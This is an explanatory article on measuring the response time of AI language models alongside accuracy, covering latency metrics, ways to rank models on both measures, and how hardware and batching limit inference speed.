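# Response time as a second measure, beside accuracy, in evaluating deployed AI models

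## What response time is, and what an accuracy score leaves out

Response time, or latency, is how long an AI model takes to answer a request. Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right. Most published comparisons of models report only accuracy, although testers can measure response time in the same run.

OpenRouter's public leaderboard for *GPQA Diamond* records response time as well as accuracy. OpenRouter is a company that passes its customers' requests on to models at many providers, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. On 1 November 2026, OpenRouter listed three models with the same accuracy, 92.8%, but very different response times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 took an average of 20 seconds per question, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash took 62 seconds, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 took six minutes.

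The amount of text each model wrote explains much of the gap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote about 2,280 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, Gemini 3.6 Flash 11,700 and Grok 4.6 20,300. Dividing these counts by the response times gives roughly 114, 189 and 56 tokens per second. Gemini wrote about two thirds faster than Claude but finished 42 seconds later because it wrote five times as much. Each answer is a single choice out of four, so nearly all of that text must be reasoning, which the model writes to itself before it answers.

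### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for each token in a working memory called the key-value cache. The hardware can process the prompt's tokens in parallel, so prefill is fast per token, but the time still grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. The model therefore takes longer to start answering a question with a long report attached than the same question alone. If the provider still has the stored results from an earlier prompt with the same opening, the model can skip prefill for that opening.

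In the second phase, called decode, the model generates one token at a time. Each token depends on all those before it, so this work can't be done in parallel as it is in the first phase. The hardware has to read the model's weights again for every new token, so the speed of its memory determines how fast tokens are generated. Most chat services stream the response, sending each token to the screen as soon as it is generated, so the user can start reading before the response is complete. Services that don't stream show nothing until the last token is ready.

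Many current models also reason before they answer. They generate reasoning tokens one at a time, in the same decode phase as the answer, and each takes as long as an answer token. A setting called reasoning effort controls how many they generate. Some services show the reasoning to the user and others hide it, and this difference distorts several of the measurements below.

### The measures, and a worked example

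Engineers have names for the intervals in this process but no agreed standard for them. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) is the fullest attempt at one. Gaikwad, an independent researcher and the draft's only author, complains that papers and tools use "throughput", "latency" and "tokens per second" inconsistently. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards but has not endorsed this draft. The first version lapsed in July 2026, and the second, posted in August, will lapse in February 2027. But its definitions are careful, and most of the definitions below agree with them.

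*Time to first token* is the time from sending a request to receiving the first token of any kind. It includes network travel, checking the user's credentials, any wait in a queue, and prefill. When prompts are short and the server has few requests, prefill takes up most of this time. Under heavy load, meaning many requests at once, the wait in the queue can take longer than everything else.

*Time to first answer token* is the time from sending the request to receiving the first token of the answer itself, after any reasoning. Gaikwad does not define this interval, so the definition here comes from *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* by Artificial Analysis, a company that times hosted models. For a model that does not reason, time to first answer token is the same as time to first token.

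*End-to-end time* stops at the last token. What lies between the first token and the last is decode, and its average pace is the *time per output token*:

time per output token = (end-to-end time − time to first token) ÷ (output tokens − 1)

The formula subtracts one because the first token already belongs to the earlier interval. Rearranged, it shows what a wait consists of:

end-to-end time = time to first token + (output tokens − 1) × time per output token

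*Output speed* is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. Measured from the first token onward, it is one divided by the time per output token, so 20 milliseconds per token is 50 tokens per second. *Throughput* is the number of tokens or requests per second that a system completes for all its users.

Two hypothetical models each write a 300-token answer. Model A does no reasoning. It starts writing after half a second, at 50 tokens per second. Model B starts after one second and writes 150 tokens per second, but it writes 3,000 reasoning tokens before its answer.

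| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| Time per output token | 20 ms | 6.7 ms |
| Output speed, first wait excluded | 50 tokens/s | 150 tokens/s |
| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 3,000 |
| Time to first answer token | 0.5 s | 21 s |
| Answer tokens | 300 | 300 |
| End-to-end time | about 6.5 s | about 23 s |

Model B generates tokens three times as fast as Model A, but its users wait three and a half times as long for the full answer because it generates 3,000 reasoning tokens first. At its current speed, it could generate about 525 reasoning tokens and still finish as soon as Model A. To generate all 3,000 and the answer in Model A's 6.5 seconds, it would need a speed of 600 tokens per second.

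Real services showed the same pattern soon after reasoning models became common. A talk at AI Engineer (2025), a conference for software developers, gave Artificial Analysis's timings for responses of 500 output tokens. The median was 4.7 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which does not reason first, and over 40 seconds for OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort.

### How each measure misleads alone

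Models A and B look almost equally fast when measured by time to first token. A live ranking had the same problem. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed Apriel-v1.5-15B-Thinker, a small reasoning model from ServiceNow, as the model with the lowest latency, at 0.17 seconds. That figure measured the time to the first reasoning token. LLMBase's comparison page *Apriel-v1.5-15B-Thinker vs Apriel-v1.6-15B-Thinker* lists 181 milliseconds to the first token for the same model and 13,951 milliseconds to the first answer token, nearly eighty times as long.

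Time to first token also depends on what the provider sends and when. If Model B's provider hid the reasoning, users would first receive the answer's first token, and the measured time would rise from 1 second to 21 with no change in the model. Without streaming, it would rise to 23 seconds because all the tokens would arrive together. Some systems send an empty token before any content, and Gaikwad asks testers to state whether they count it.

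Output speed has a different weakness, which is that a model scores well for writing quickly whether or not anyone wants the text. Beyond a fairly low speed, writing faster doesn't help a reader. Gaikwad calculates that 50 milliseconds per token is about 900 words of English per minute, much faster than most people read. Speed matters much more for reasoning, because the user has to wait for all of it before the answer starts.

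Artificial Analysis, where many people look up output speed, also changed its definition on 3 November 2026. It used to measure speed from the arrival of the first tokens. It now divides the number of tokens by the duration of the whole request, including the initial wait. For Model A's 300-token answer, this lowers the figure from 50 tokens per second to about 46. For a 30-token answer, it would fall from 50 to about 28. Figures from before and after the change are therefore not comparable, even if the service itself stayed the same.

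Hidden reasoning is a good reason to prefer the newer definition, though. Suppose again that the provider hides Model B's reasoning but includes it in the reported count of 3,300 tokens. The formula for time per output token then divides the two seconds after the first visible token by 3,299, which gives 0.6 milliseconds per token, or about 1,650 tokens per second, eleven times the true speed. Dividing all the tokens by all the time gives about 143 tokens per second whether the reasoning is visible or not.

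End-to-end time comes closest to what users care about when they need a finished answer, but it depends heavily on length, because a model that replies curtly finishes before one that explains itself. Gaikwad recommends that testers hold output length constant or divide the time by the number of tokens. This works well for comparing two servers that run the same model, but in a comparison of two models it can remove a difference in waiting time that users notice. Model A takes 6.5 seconds to write 300 tokens, or 22 milliseconds per token, while Model B takes 23 seconds to write 3,300, or 7 milliseconds per token, so the slower answer again gets the better score. A comparison of models should include the effect of answer length, because how much a model writes is part of how it behaves.

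End-to-end time, by contrast, overstates the wait when a person reads the answer as it streams. Someone reading Model A's reply can start after half a second and mostly doesn't notice the remaining six. But a program that needs the complete answer before it can act doesn't benefit from streaming.

Throughput measures how much the operator gets from the hardware more than how quickly each user gets an answer. Suppose a server gives a single user 100 tokens per second, and gives 64 simultaneous users 30 each. Going from one user to 64 raises throughput from 100 to 1,920 tokens per second, but slows each answer to less than a third of its original speed. The operator benefits from the extra output, but an advertisement that quotes 1,920 tokens per second as the "speed" will mislead customers.

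### What the clock is timing

A response time also depends on how much of the system is timed. Gaikwad distinguishes three boundaries for the measurement. The narrowest includes only the model and the software that runs it. A wider one adds the hosted service around the model, called an endpoint, which is one provider's copy that customers reach over the internet through a programming interface (API). The widest covers an entire agent, a system in which the model works in steps, looks things up and runs tools until it has completed a task.

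A companion draft, Gaikwad's *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving* (2026), lists what each measurement boundary includes. Timing the bare model leaves out the external network, credential checks, limits on how many requests a customer may send, safety filters, and load balancing between machines. Timing the service includes most of these. Timing the agent adds document search, the tools, and the logic that decides on the next step. A tester with a local deployment, which is a model on hardware the tester controls, can measure the bare model, but a customer of a hosted service can only measure the service. Gaikwad would require testers to state which boundary they used and would forbid direct comparison across boundaries without some adjustment.

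A model's response time on single questions can be a poor guide to its speed as an agent, as two of OpenAI's models show. On GPQA Diamond, where each question goes to a hosted service, OpenRouter reports the same accuracy for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, 94.4%, and similar average times, 52 and 57 seconds. Google's benchmark for Android programming times whole agents as they work through 30 software tasks. According to Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* for 11 November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 29.3% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 28.0%, a difference well within the margin of error, but GPT-6.1 Sol took 26.6 hours to complete the set, more than three times as long as GPT-6 Astra's 7.9.

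That ratio depends on the models' settings as well as the models themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol ran at the "max" setting and GPT-6 Astra at "high", and higher reasoning effort usually means more tokens. An agent's time also depends on how many times it calls the model, how often it goes back to repair a mistake, and how long the tools take to run. A single answer involves none of these, so their effect can't be inferred from the 52 and 57 seconds. The slower agent was also much cheaper, at about $100 for a full run against $376, so a buyer in no hurry might well prefer it.

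Measurements of agents may differ in what they time. When Artificial Analysis times an agent over several turns, it adds up the waits for the model and excludes the time tools take between them. This suits a comparison of endpoints, because the provider isn't responsible for a slow tool, but the person who set the task also waits for the tools.

### Typical waits and bad ones

The same request to the same service takes a different time on each run, so any single figure summarizes many runs. OpenRouter reports average seconds per question, and a few very slow runs can raise an average considerably. Engineers usually prefer percentiles. Half of all requests finish within the median time, or p50, and 99% finish within the p99.

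In a sample report that Gaikwad made up to show the format, 10,000 requests have a median time to first token of 127 milliseconds, a 99th percentile (p99) of 524 and a maximum of 1,243. A user who sends one request will probably not get a response slower than the p99, but an agent that calls the model 100 times in a row has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one, assuming slow requests occur independently.

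Long waits are also harder to measure than typical ones because there are fewer of them. Gaikwad puts the minimum at 100 requests for a median and 1,000 for a p99. Even with 1,000 requests, only ten are slower than the p99, so timing a model on 50 questions is not enough to report one.

### The case for a second measure

Among the three models that scored 92.8%, the longest average wait was eighteen times the shortest, a difference that accuracy scores don't show. The two measures are also related. According to the research group Epoch AI, halving the error rate along the frontier between accuracy and running time typically makes a model two to six times slower, so a ranking by accuracy alone will tend to put slow models at the top. Whether that matters depends on the time limit, the longest response time that a given use can accept. A pharmacist with a customer at the counter may have a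 limit of a few seconds, while a chemist who leaves a problem running overnight has almost no limit. The chemist can therefore safely choose a model by accuracy alone, but the pharmacist must also consider response time.

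## Ranking models on two measures: the theory

The case for reporting response time beside accuracy depends on three premises, all of them necessary. First, an answer's usefulness depends on when it arrives as well as whether it is right. Second, a model's accuracy does not determine its response time. Third, testers can measure response time well enough to inform a choice. If accuracy determined response time, for example, the pharmacist could work out the wait from an accuracy ranking and would not need a separate column for response time.

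### Late answers are worth less

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to recognise each object and react before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but a correct classification has no value if it comes after the object has gone. The time available varies with the speed of the belt and the number of objects.

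In other work, the value of an answer falls gradually with delay. Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) splits the value of a computation into two parts: the benefit of the best action that the result makes possible, such as a better treatment for a patient, and the drawbacks of the computation itself, including the delay for the waiting physician. More computation is worthwhile only while the added benefit outweighs the added drawbacks. Under time pressure, a rough method can therefore have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even if its answer is certain to be worse. In some tests of AI models, the value of an action also depends on the state of the world when the action arrives.

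The premise is false for some work, such as the chemist's overnight problem. It is also false for a company that runs 10,000 questions overnight, many at a time, but only if the questions are independent. Suppose instead that an agent has to complete 500 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. This takes more than eight hours at 60 seconds per step and less than an hour and a half at 10 seconds, so the slower model may not finish by morning.

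### Accuracy does not determine response time

Response time and accuracy are related, but Epoch AI estimated the relation only for models on the frontier, which are the fastest at their level of accuracy. A model that isn't on the frontier can be both slow and inaccurate.

*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) tested language models that turn plain-language questions about road crashes into database queries. The stronger general-purpose and coding models took a median of about 3 to 4 seconds of model time, while two reasoning models took 11.3 and 56.2 seconds and were less accurate. Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) also found a slower model doing worse in *EmailBench*, which tests agents that handle email and calendars. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 33.5% of 206 tasks and took an average of 27 seconds per task, while a model labelled o3 completed 22.3% and took 67 seconds. Each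 model ran the tasks only once, and the researchers did not verify which public model each label stood for.

*Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) compared nine configurations of models that forecast series of numbers, such as electricity demand, on a data-centre graphics card. Seven had response times within a factor of 4.5 of each other, although their skill scores differed by up to 8.4 points. The study concluded that there is no trade-off between speed and skill among these models.

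Price can be a poor guide to response time, even though a model that writes more tokens usually both costs more and takes longer. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared hosted copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In the last quarter of 2025, most providers listed popular models within 5% of the official price, but time to first token and output speed varied much more between providers of the same model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, sending requests to selected providers instead of the official service raised average output speed, excluding the wait for the first token, by about 90%. The data came from AI Ping, a routing service run by the researchers' employer, which benefits from such a finding. AI Ping's customers do seem to care about the difference, since 77.1% of default routing configurations put performance first.

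Spending more computation on a question can also raise the price without adding much to the response time. In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) points out that voting can take roughly as long as a single answer if the votes run in parallel. Ten votes then cost ten times as much as one without making the user wait much longer. Reasoning that is ten times as long also costs about ten times as much, but the user has to wait for all of it. On Google's Android benchmark, by contrast, the slower of the two agents cost about a quarter as much as the faster one.

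### Measuring response time well enough to choose

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) timed four models on 866 responses each, from 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. The differences in response time were far too large to be due to chance, but the models' ranking depended on whether the study used the median or the mean. Grok 4 had the lowest median, 32.0 seconds, and GPT-5 the highest, 57.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest mean, 57.6 seconds. Grok 4's mean was higher because a quarter of its responses took more than 130 seconds, and the longest took 508.

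Much of Grok 4's slowness came from questions with figures, on which its median response time was 133.6 seconds, compared with 17.4 seconds for text alone. Someone with only text questions can learn a lot from these timings if the study reports the two kinds separately, but much less if it only names a single fastest model. Timings like these also can't settle small differences, such as whether a model that averages 31 seconds is really faster than one that averages 32.

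A more serious objection is that response time is a property of a deployment, not of a model. Li and colleagues argue for measuring a combination of provider, model, task and time, and found that several models responded faster at the end of the quarter than in their first week on a service. Hardware can change how models rank as well as their response times. When *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* moved its nine configurations from the graphics card to a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, the order of the middle seven changed.

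Response time depends on the deployment as well as the model, so each result should be labeled with the provider, settings and date. It is still worth reporting because people use deployments and experience their response times. Accuracy also depends partly on the deployment. Higher reasoning effort can raise it, and a provider can lower it through quantization, storing the model's numbers with fewer bits.

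Response time also depends partly on the model itself, because the number of tokens it writes at a given setting doesn't depend on the speed of the server. If Grok 4.6 had written its GPQA Diamond answers at Claude Sonnet 5.5's speed, it would have taken about three minutes per question instead of six, but still nine times as long as Claude because it writes nine times as much. If testers report token counts beside response times, readers can make this calculation for other services.

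Response time would still matter on faster hardware. If chips became ten times faster, a model that now takes 60 seconds would take 6, which is fast enough for a user with a limit of ten seconds but not for one with a limit of two. Developers can also use the extra speed for more reasoning. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) observes that methods that use more computation on each question do so for higher accuracy, and that evaluations of them typically overlook the added latency. An operator cannot shorten one long chain of reasoning just by adding chips, because each token depends on the ones before it. ThreadWeaver's method splits the reasoning into parallel threads, and the paper measures speed by the number of tokens in the longest thread, since the user has to wait for that one.

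### Four ways to use two measures

Suppose a tester has measured the accuracy and response time of four models on the same questions and must decide how to use the two measures.

| | Accuracy | Response time | Score at 0.05 points per second | Score at 0.5 points per second | Score at 2 points per second | Accuracy ÷ seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 60 s | 87.0 | 60.0 | −30.0 | 1.5 |
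| Q | 84% | 10 s | 83.5 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 8.4 |
| R | 80% | 12 s | 79.4 | 74.0 | 56.0 | 6.7 |
| S | 70% | 1 s | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 | 70.0 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Q dominates R because it is both more accurate and faster, so someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose R over Q. The models that no other model dominates, here P, Q and S, form the Pareto frontier.

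This method can be used without deciding how much a second is worth, but it often leaves many models to choose from. Five of the eight agents in EmailBench are on the frontier. Zellinger and Thomson's main complaint in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) is that a buyer cannot use a frontier to choose between a cheap model that makes mistakes and an expensive one that makes few.

A model's place on the frontier also depends on which other models the tester included. Without Q, R would be on the frontier. Small measurement errors can change the result too. With 206 tasks, as in EmailBench, the 95% interval around Claude Sonnet 4.5's score extends about 6.4 points in each direction, so a test of that size could easily put R ahead of Q on accuracy.

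**One method is to choose the most accurate model within a time limit.** With no limit, that model is P. With a limit of 15 seconds it is Q, and with a limit of 2 seconds only S qualifies. This method suits the conveyor belt and any other work with a real deadline. The reverse is to set a minimum accuracy and choose the fastest model that reaches it. *PRIME* (2026), which tested models on algorithmic problems, found that Qwen3-8B was the fastest with more than 80% accuracy, at 148 milliseconds and 83.8%.

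A typical response time can be a bad guide to whether a model meets a deadline. In the study of crash data, one reasoning model had a median model time of 11.3 seconds, but its 95th percentile for the whole request was about 475 seconds. Another had a median of 56.2 seconds and a 95th percentile of only about 110 seconds. With a two-minute limit, the second model would miss the deadline less often, even though it is usually slower.

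Counting each late answer as wrong is therefore better than comparing a model's average time with the limit. Suppose Q's 10 seconds is a median and only 80% of its answers arrive within the 15-second limit. If late answers are as likely to be right as prompt ones, Q answers 67% of questions correctly in time, and S, which always takes one second, overtakes it with 70%.

A time limit makes little sense where there is no real deadline. A 15-second limit, for example, treats an answer after 14.9 seconds as no worse than one after a second, and an answer after 15.1 seconds as worthless. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that researchers favour such limits because the information technology industry uses them in its service targets, and that these limits suit other kinds of work less well.

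**Accuracy minus a cost per second.** Here the buyer decides how many percentage points of accuracy a second of waiting is worth and subtracts that cost:

score = accuracy − cost per second × response time

P and Q have equal scores when 90 − 60c = 84 − 10c, which gives a time penalty c of 0.12 points per second. Q and S have equal scores when 84 − 10c = 70 − c, which gives about 1.56. P therefore has the highest score when c is below 0.12, Q when c is between 0.12 and 1.56, and S when c is above 1.56. R never has the highest score, because Q scores higher than R whatever the penalty.

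Zellinger and Thomson score each answer in dollars by adding the price of running the model, the response time multiplied by a "price of latency", and a "price of error" if the answer is wrong. The price of latency is what the user would pay to save a second, and the price of error is what the user would pay to avoid a mistake. For a hospital that uses a model to write medical notes, they suggest more than $100 per error and perhaps $1 per minute of waiting, equivalent to a wage of $60 an hour. For search in an online shop, they suggest about $1 per error, but even a tenth of a second of waiting is expensive because slow pages drive customers away.

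These prices can be converted into points per second. If an error costs $100, one percentage point of accuracy is worth $1 per question, so waiting at $1 per minute costs about 0.017 points per second, and P wins. At $10 per error the cost is 0.17 points and Q wins. At $1 per error it is 1.7 points, and S wins even if the shop values its customers' time no more highly than the hospital values its staff's. (These figures leave out the price of running each model.)

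The prices are hard to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice payments. They assume an average payment of $500,000 and about one lawsuit for every 1,500 wrong diagnoses, which gives $333, although in the same passage they also put the figure at about $1,000. The estimate leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so the true price is probably much higher. But a rough figure may be enough, because at $1 per minute, P is the best of the four models whenever an error costs more than about $14.

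Zellinger and Thomson also applied the method to six models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long. If waiting cost nothing, as in overnight work, the reasoning models were on average the better choice once an error cost more than $0.20. When waiting cost up to $5 per minute, they were generally the better choice if an error cost more than $10. At $10 per minute, the threshold was $100. The paper's introduction gives lower thresholds, $0.01 with free waiting and $10 at $10 per minute, so the exact figures are uncertain. The models are now old, but the threshold should still rise with the price of waiting for newer ones.

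A constant penalty per second can miss good models. Suppose a fifth model, T, scores 74% in 5 seconds. No other model dominates it, and it is the best choice when the limit is 5 seconds. But T beats Q only if the penalty is more than 2 points per second, and beats S only if it is less than 1, so T never ranks first under this method. Zellinger and Thomson think the problem is minor because an operator can send some questions at random to one model and the rest to another. If 60% go to S and 40% to Q, the average accuracy is 75.6% and the average time is 4.6 seconds, both better than T's. This doesn't help a user with a limit of 5 seconds, though, because four in ten answers still take 10 seconds.

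**A single ratio.** Dividing accuracy by seconds seems to require no limit or price. S scores 70 on this ratio, more than eight times Q's score, so it would rank above Q for the hospital as well as the shop. A program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would rank above both, scoring 500 if it is right 50% of the time and takes 0.1 seconds.

Singh and colleagues calculated this ratio for their email agents. The model labelled GPT-5 came first, with 1.54 points per second, although it completed only 20.9% of the tasks, the lowest share of the eight models. In 71 of the 206 tasks it failed without using any tools, which took little time. The researchers call the ratio "one preference rule, not a universal ranking".

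One defence of the ratio is that it measures correct answers per second. That would be the right measure for someone who has an endless supply of questions, handles them one at a time and loses nothing from a wrong answer. Another defence inverts the ratio, since seconds divided by accuracy is the average time to a correct answer if the user keeps trying until the model gets it right. *Cost-of-Pass* applies the same reasoning to money. Zellinger and Thomson object that a model which gets a question wrong will often get it wrong again, so repeated attempts don't reliably produce a correct answer. The user also has to be able to recognize the correct answer.

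*PRIME* divides accuracy by the logarithm of response time rather than by response time itself. This reduces the advantage of very fast models, but the ranking then depends on the unit of time, so the score isn't a sound basis for choosing a model. With times in milliseconds, the coin-tosser beats S, which beats P, Q and R. With the same times in microseconds, Q comes first and the coin-tosser last.

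### Models that can take more or less time

So far each model has had one accuracy and one response time, but raising a model's reasoning effort can make it slower and more accurate. Dean and Boddy's theory deals with this case. They introduced the term *anytime algorithm* for a procedure that can stop at any moment and still return an answer, with answers that improve in a regular way as it runs longer. The procedure's *performance profile* is a graph of the answer's value against the time spent on it.

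Unlike anytime algorithms, most procedures return nothing until they finish, and extra time afterwards doesn't improve the result. Dean and Boddy concluded that such procedures do well enough if the available time hardly varies and few other tasks compete for it. Where the time varies a lot, anytime algorithms do better. A model that reasons before it answers is usually not an anytime algorithm, because a user who interrupts it after ten seconds may have no answer. The effort setting lets the user choose a longer or shorter run in advance, but it doesn't make the run interruptible.

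A performance profile also explains the thresholds in the example. Suppose that S, Q and P are one model at low, medium and high effort. Going from low to medium adds 14 points of accuracy in 9 seconds, or 1.56 points per second. Going from medium to high adds 6 points in 50 seconds, or 0.12 points per second. These rates are the thresholds at which the best choice changed. By Horvitz's rule, the user should raise the effort as long as the next step adds more accuracy per second than the user would give up to avoid a second of waiting.

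Dean and Boddy used the same idea to divide one processor's time between several tasks with different deadlines. Their method works backwards from the last deadline, giving each small slice of time to whichever eligible task will gain most from it. If returns diminish steadily, the schedule can be brought as close to optimal as desired by making the slices small enough. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder problem of a system made up of several anytime algorithms, where a controller must decide how much time to give each one.

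To draw a performance profile, a tester has to run the same questions at several settings rather than compare a model's quick answers with its slow ones. In the Iranian exam study, incorrect answers took longer than correct ones for all four models, probably because hard questions cause both long reasoning and mistakes. A tester who read those figures as a profile might conclude that thinking longer makes a model worse.

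### Psychology's combined scores

Psychologists have the same problem with people, who make more mistakes when they hurry. As *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control* notes, this speed-accuracy trade-off makes reaction times or error rates hard to interpret on their own. One group may respond faster than another only because it is less careful. Psychologists have therefore looked for scores that combine the two measures.

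The best known is the *inverse efficiency score*, which *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* traces to the psychologists Townsend and Ashby. It divides the average time of a person's correct responses by the share of responses that are correct, so lower scores are better. Someone who takes 900 milliseconds and is right 90% of the time scores 1,000 milliseconds. The score is the reciprocal of the ratio in the example, so it ranks the four models in the same order, with S first at 1.4 seconds and P last at 67 seconds.

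It also has the same fault of giving too much weight to speed. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* examined the score in experiments on people's sense of quantity, found that it followed response time much more closely than accuracy, and judged it inadequate as a combined measure. In *Telephone Games*, Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026) examined how the score became popular. The sources researchers usually cite for it never endorsed it for general use, and recent validation studies found that it serves none of its main purposes well.

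Other psychologists have had better results with inverse efficiency. *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* (Vandierendonck, 2018) tested it and two other combined scores on data from 13 experiments in which people switched between tasks. All three were good at detecting effects in either speed or accuracy. But a buyer needs to decide how much accuracy each second saved is worth, which is harder than detecting that two conditions differ.

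The *balanced integration score* gives speed and accuracy equal weight. *Examining the effects of passive and active strategies on behavior* describes the calculation, in which the researcher converts accuracy and response time into standard deviations above or below their averages, then subtracts the standardized time from the standardized accuracy. *Same same but different* (Liesefeld and Janczyk, 2022) reports that the score corrects for differences between groups in how they trade speed for accuracy. A similar score, the linear integrated speed-accuracy score, failed to do so in the paper's simulations because it standardizes the measures differently.

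That correction helps a psychologist compare people's ability regardless of how hasty or cautious they were. A buyer of AI models has a different aim, because the buyer has to choose the balance between speed and accuracy. Of the four models, Q has the highest balanced score (0.76), followed by R (0.21), P (−0.41) and S (−0.57). R, which nobody should choose, therefore ranks above two models on the frontier.

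Equal weight also sets how many points of accuracy count as much as one second of response time. The standard deviation among the four models is 8.4 points for accuracy and 26.6 seconds for response time, so the rate is 8.4 ÷ 26.6, or about 0.32 points per second. This rate depends only on which models are in the test. If the tester adds a model that scores 92% but takes ten minutes, the spread of response times grows about tenfold and the rate falls to 0.03 points per second. P then moves from third place to first, although neither P nor the needs of the person choosing have changed.

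## Timing models on hardware the tester controls

A tester who runs a model on their own machine can hold constant most of what varies on a hosted service, including the network, the software version and the number of other users. If they change one thing and the response time shifts by more than the usual noise, they know the cause. They can also use simple arithmetic to estimate roughly how fast a given machine can run a given model before timing it.

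### Why arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode

To process one token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of its parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. The hardware also has to read the parameters from memory, but it reads them only once for all the tokens it processes in the same pass.

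Suppose the weights take 4 bits each, so that the whole model is 4 GB. The computer's memory delivers 100 GB per second, and its processor performs 10 trillion operations per second. Reading the weights takes 40 milliseconds. In prefill, a 1,000-token prompt needs 16 trillion operations, which take 1.6 seconds, so the time spent reading weights hardly matters. In decode, each pass produces only one token, so the arithmetic takes 1.6 milliseconds and the processor spends most of its time waiting for the weights.

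This gives a ceiling on the output speed for a single user:

maximum output speed = memory speed ÷ bytes read per token

For the 4 GB model, the maximum speed is 100 ÷ 4, or 25 tokens per second. The same model at 16 bits per weight takes up 16 GB and can't exceed about 6 tokens per second on the same computer, however fast the processor is.

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their weights for each token. A sparse model that uses 3 billion parameters per token reads 1.5 GB per token at 4 bits and could reach about 67 tokens per second. But the next token may need different weights, so all of them still have to fit in memory. GLM-4.7, for example, uses 32 billion of its 355 billion parameters per token. At 4 bits it reads 16 GB per token but takes up about 178 GB of memory.

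Real speeds are lower than the ceiling because memory rarely delivers its full advertised speed, and because the hardware must also read the key-value cache for each new token, which takes longer as the conversation grows. Speculative decoding can get past the ceiling by using a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass. If two tokens per pass are correct, the ceiling in the example rises from 25 to 50 tokens per second, before counting the time the draft model takes.

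Doubling the length of a prompt multiplies the computation in prefill by between two and four. The work of relating each token to all the tokens before it quadruples, while the rest only doubles, so the factor is close to two for short prompts and rises with length. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, treat prefill as quadratic overall, so their estimate that a 32,000-token prompt needs four times as much computation as a 16,000-token one is too high.

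### Serving many users at once

Since one reading of the weights can serve many tokens, an operator can add other users' requests to the same pass, which is called batching. In the example, 25 users need 25 × 1.6 = 40 milliseconds of arithmetic per pass, as long as the reading takes. If the two overlap perfectly, each user gets 25 tokens per second, and total throughput rises from 25 to 625 tokens per second. With 50 users, the arithmetic takes 80 milliseconds, so total throughput stays at 625 and each user gets 12.5 tokens per second.

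In practice the slowdown starts much earlier, partly because the hardware has to read a separate key-value cache for each user. Stuhlmann, Fadel Argerich and Fürst (2025) measured this with *Bench360*, a tool for testing local deployments. They ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on an NVIDIA A30, a data-centre graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They used several inference engines, the programs that load a model and schedule its work. The speeds per request below are the measured throughput divided by the batch size.

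| Requests in the batch | vLLM, throughput | vLLM, per request | TGI, throughput | TGI, per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 319 tokens/s | 19.9 tokens/s | 173 tokens/s | 10.8 tokens/s |
| 32 | 443 | 13.8 | 228 | 7.1 |
| 64 | 733 | 11.5 | 246 | 3.8 |
| 128 | 964 | 7.5 | 263 | 2.1 |

With the vLLM engine, making the batch eight times as large tripled throughput but cut each request's speed by more than 60%. With TGI, going from 64 to 128 requests raised throughput by only 7% and nearly halved each request's speed.

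A system's measured speed means little unless the tester also reports the number of simultaneous requests. Several public benchmarks instead plot a curve of throughput against speed per user, which testers produce by repeating the same run at different loads. An example in NVIDIA's *AIPerf* documentation uses 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 simultaneous requests.

MLPerf Endpoints is a benchmark of this kind from MLCommons, an industry group. MLCommons (2026) plots the results as steps rather than joining the measured points with a line. If a system was measured at 30 and 60 tokens per second per user, a line would suggest a throughput at 45 that nobody had measured, and the system might run out of memory at that speed.

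The first full version came out on 9 November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) used it to compare two of its own systems running Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user. The older GB300 system handled 48 requests at once and produced 2,210 tokens per second. The new Vera Rubin system handled 1,024 and produced 41,414. The new system's output per kilowatt was about eleven times as high. However, its time to first token at the 90th percentile was 4.7 seconds, compared with 2.3 on the old one, so a minimum speed per user doesn't guarantee equal waits for the first token. NVIDIA also chose the point on the curve at which to compare the systems, and MLCommons had not yet verified the Vera Rubin results.

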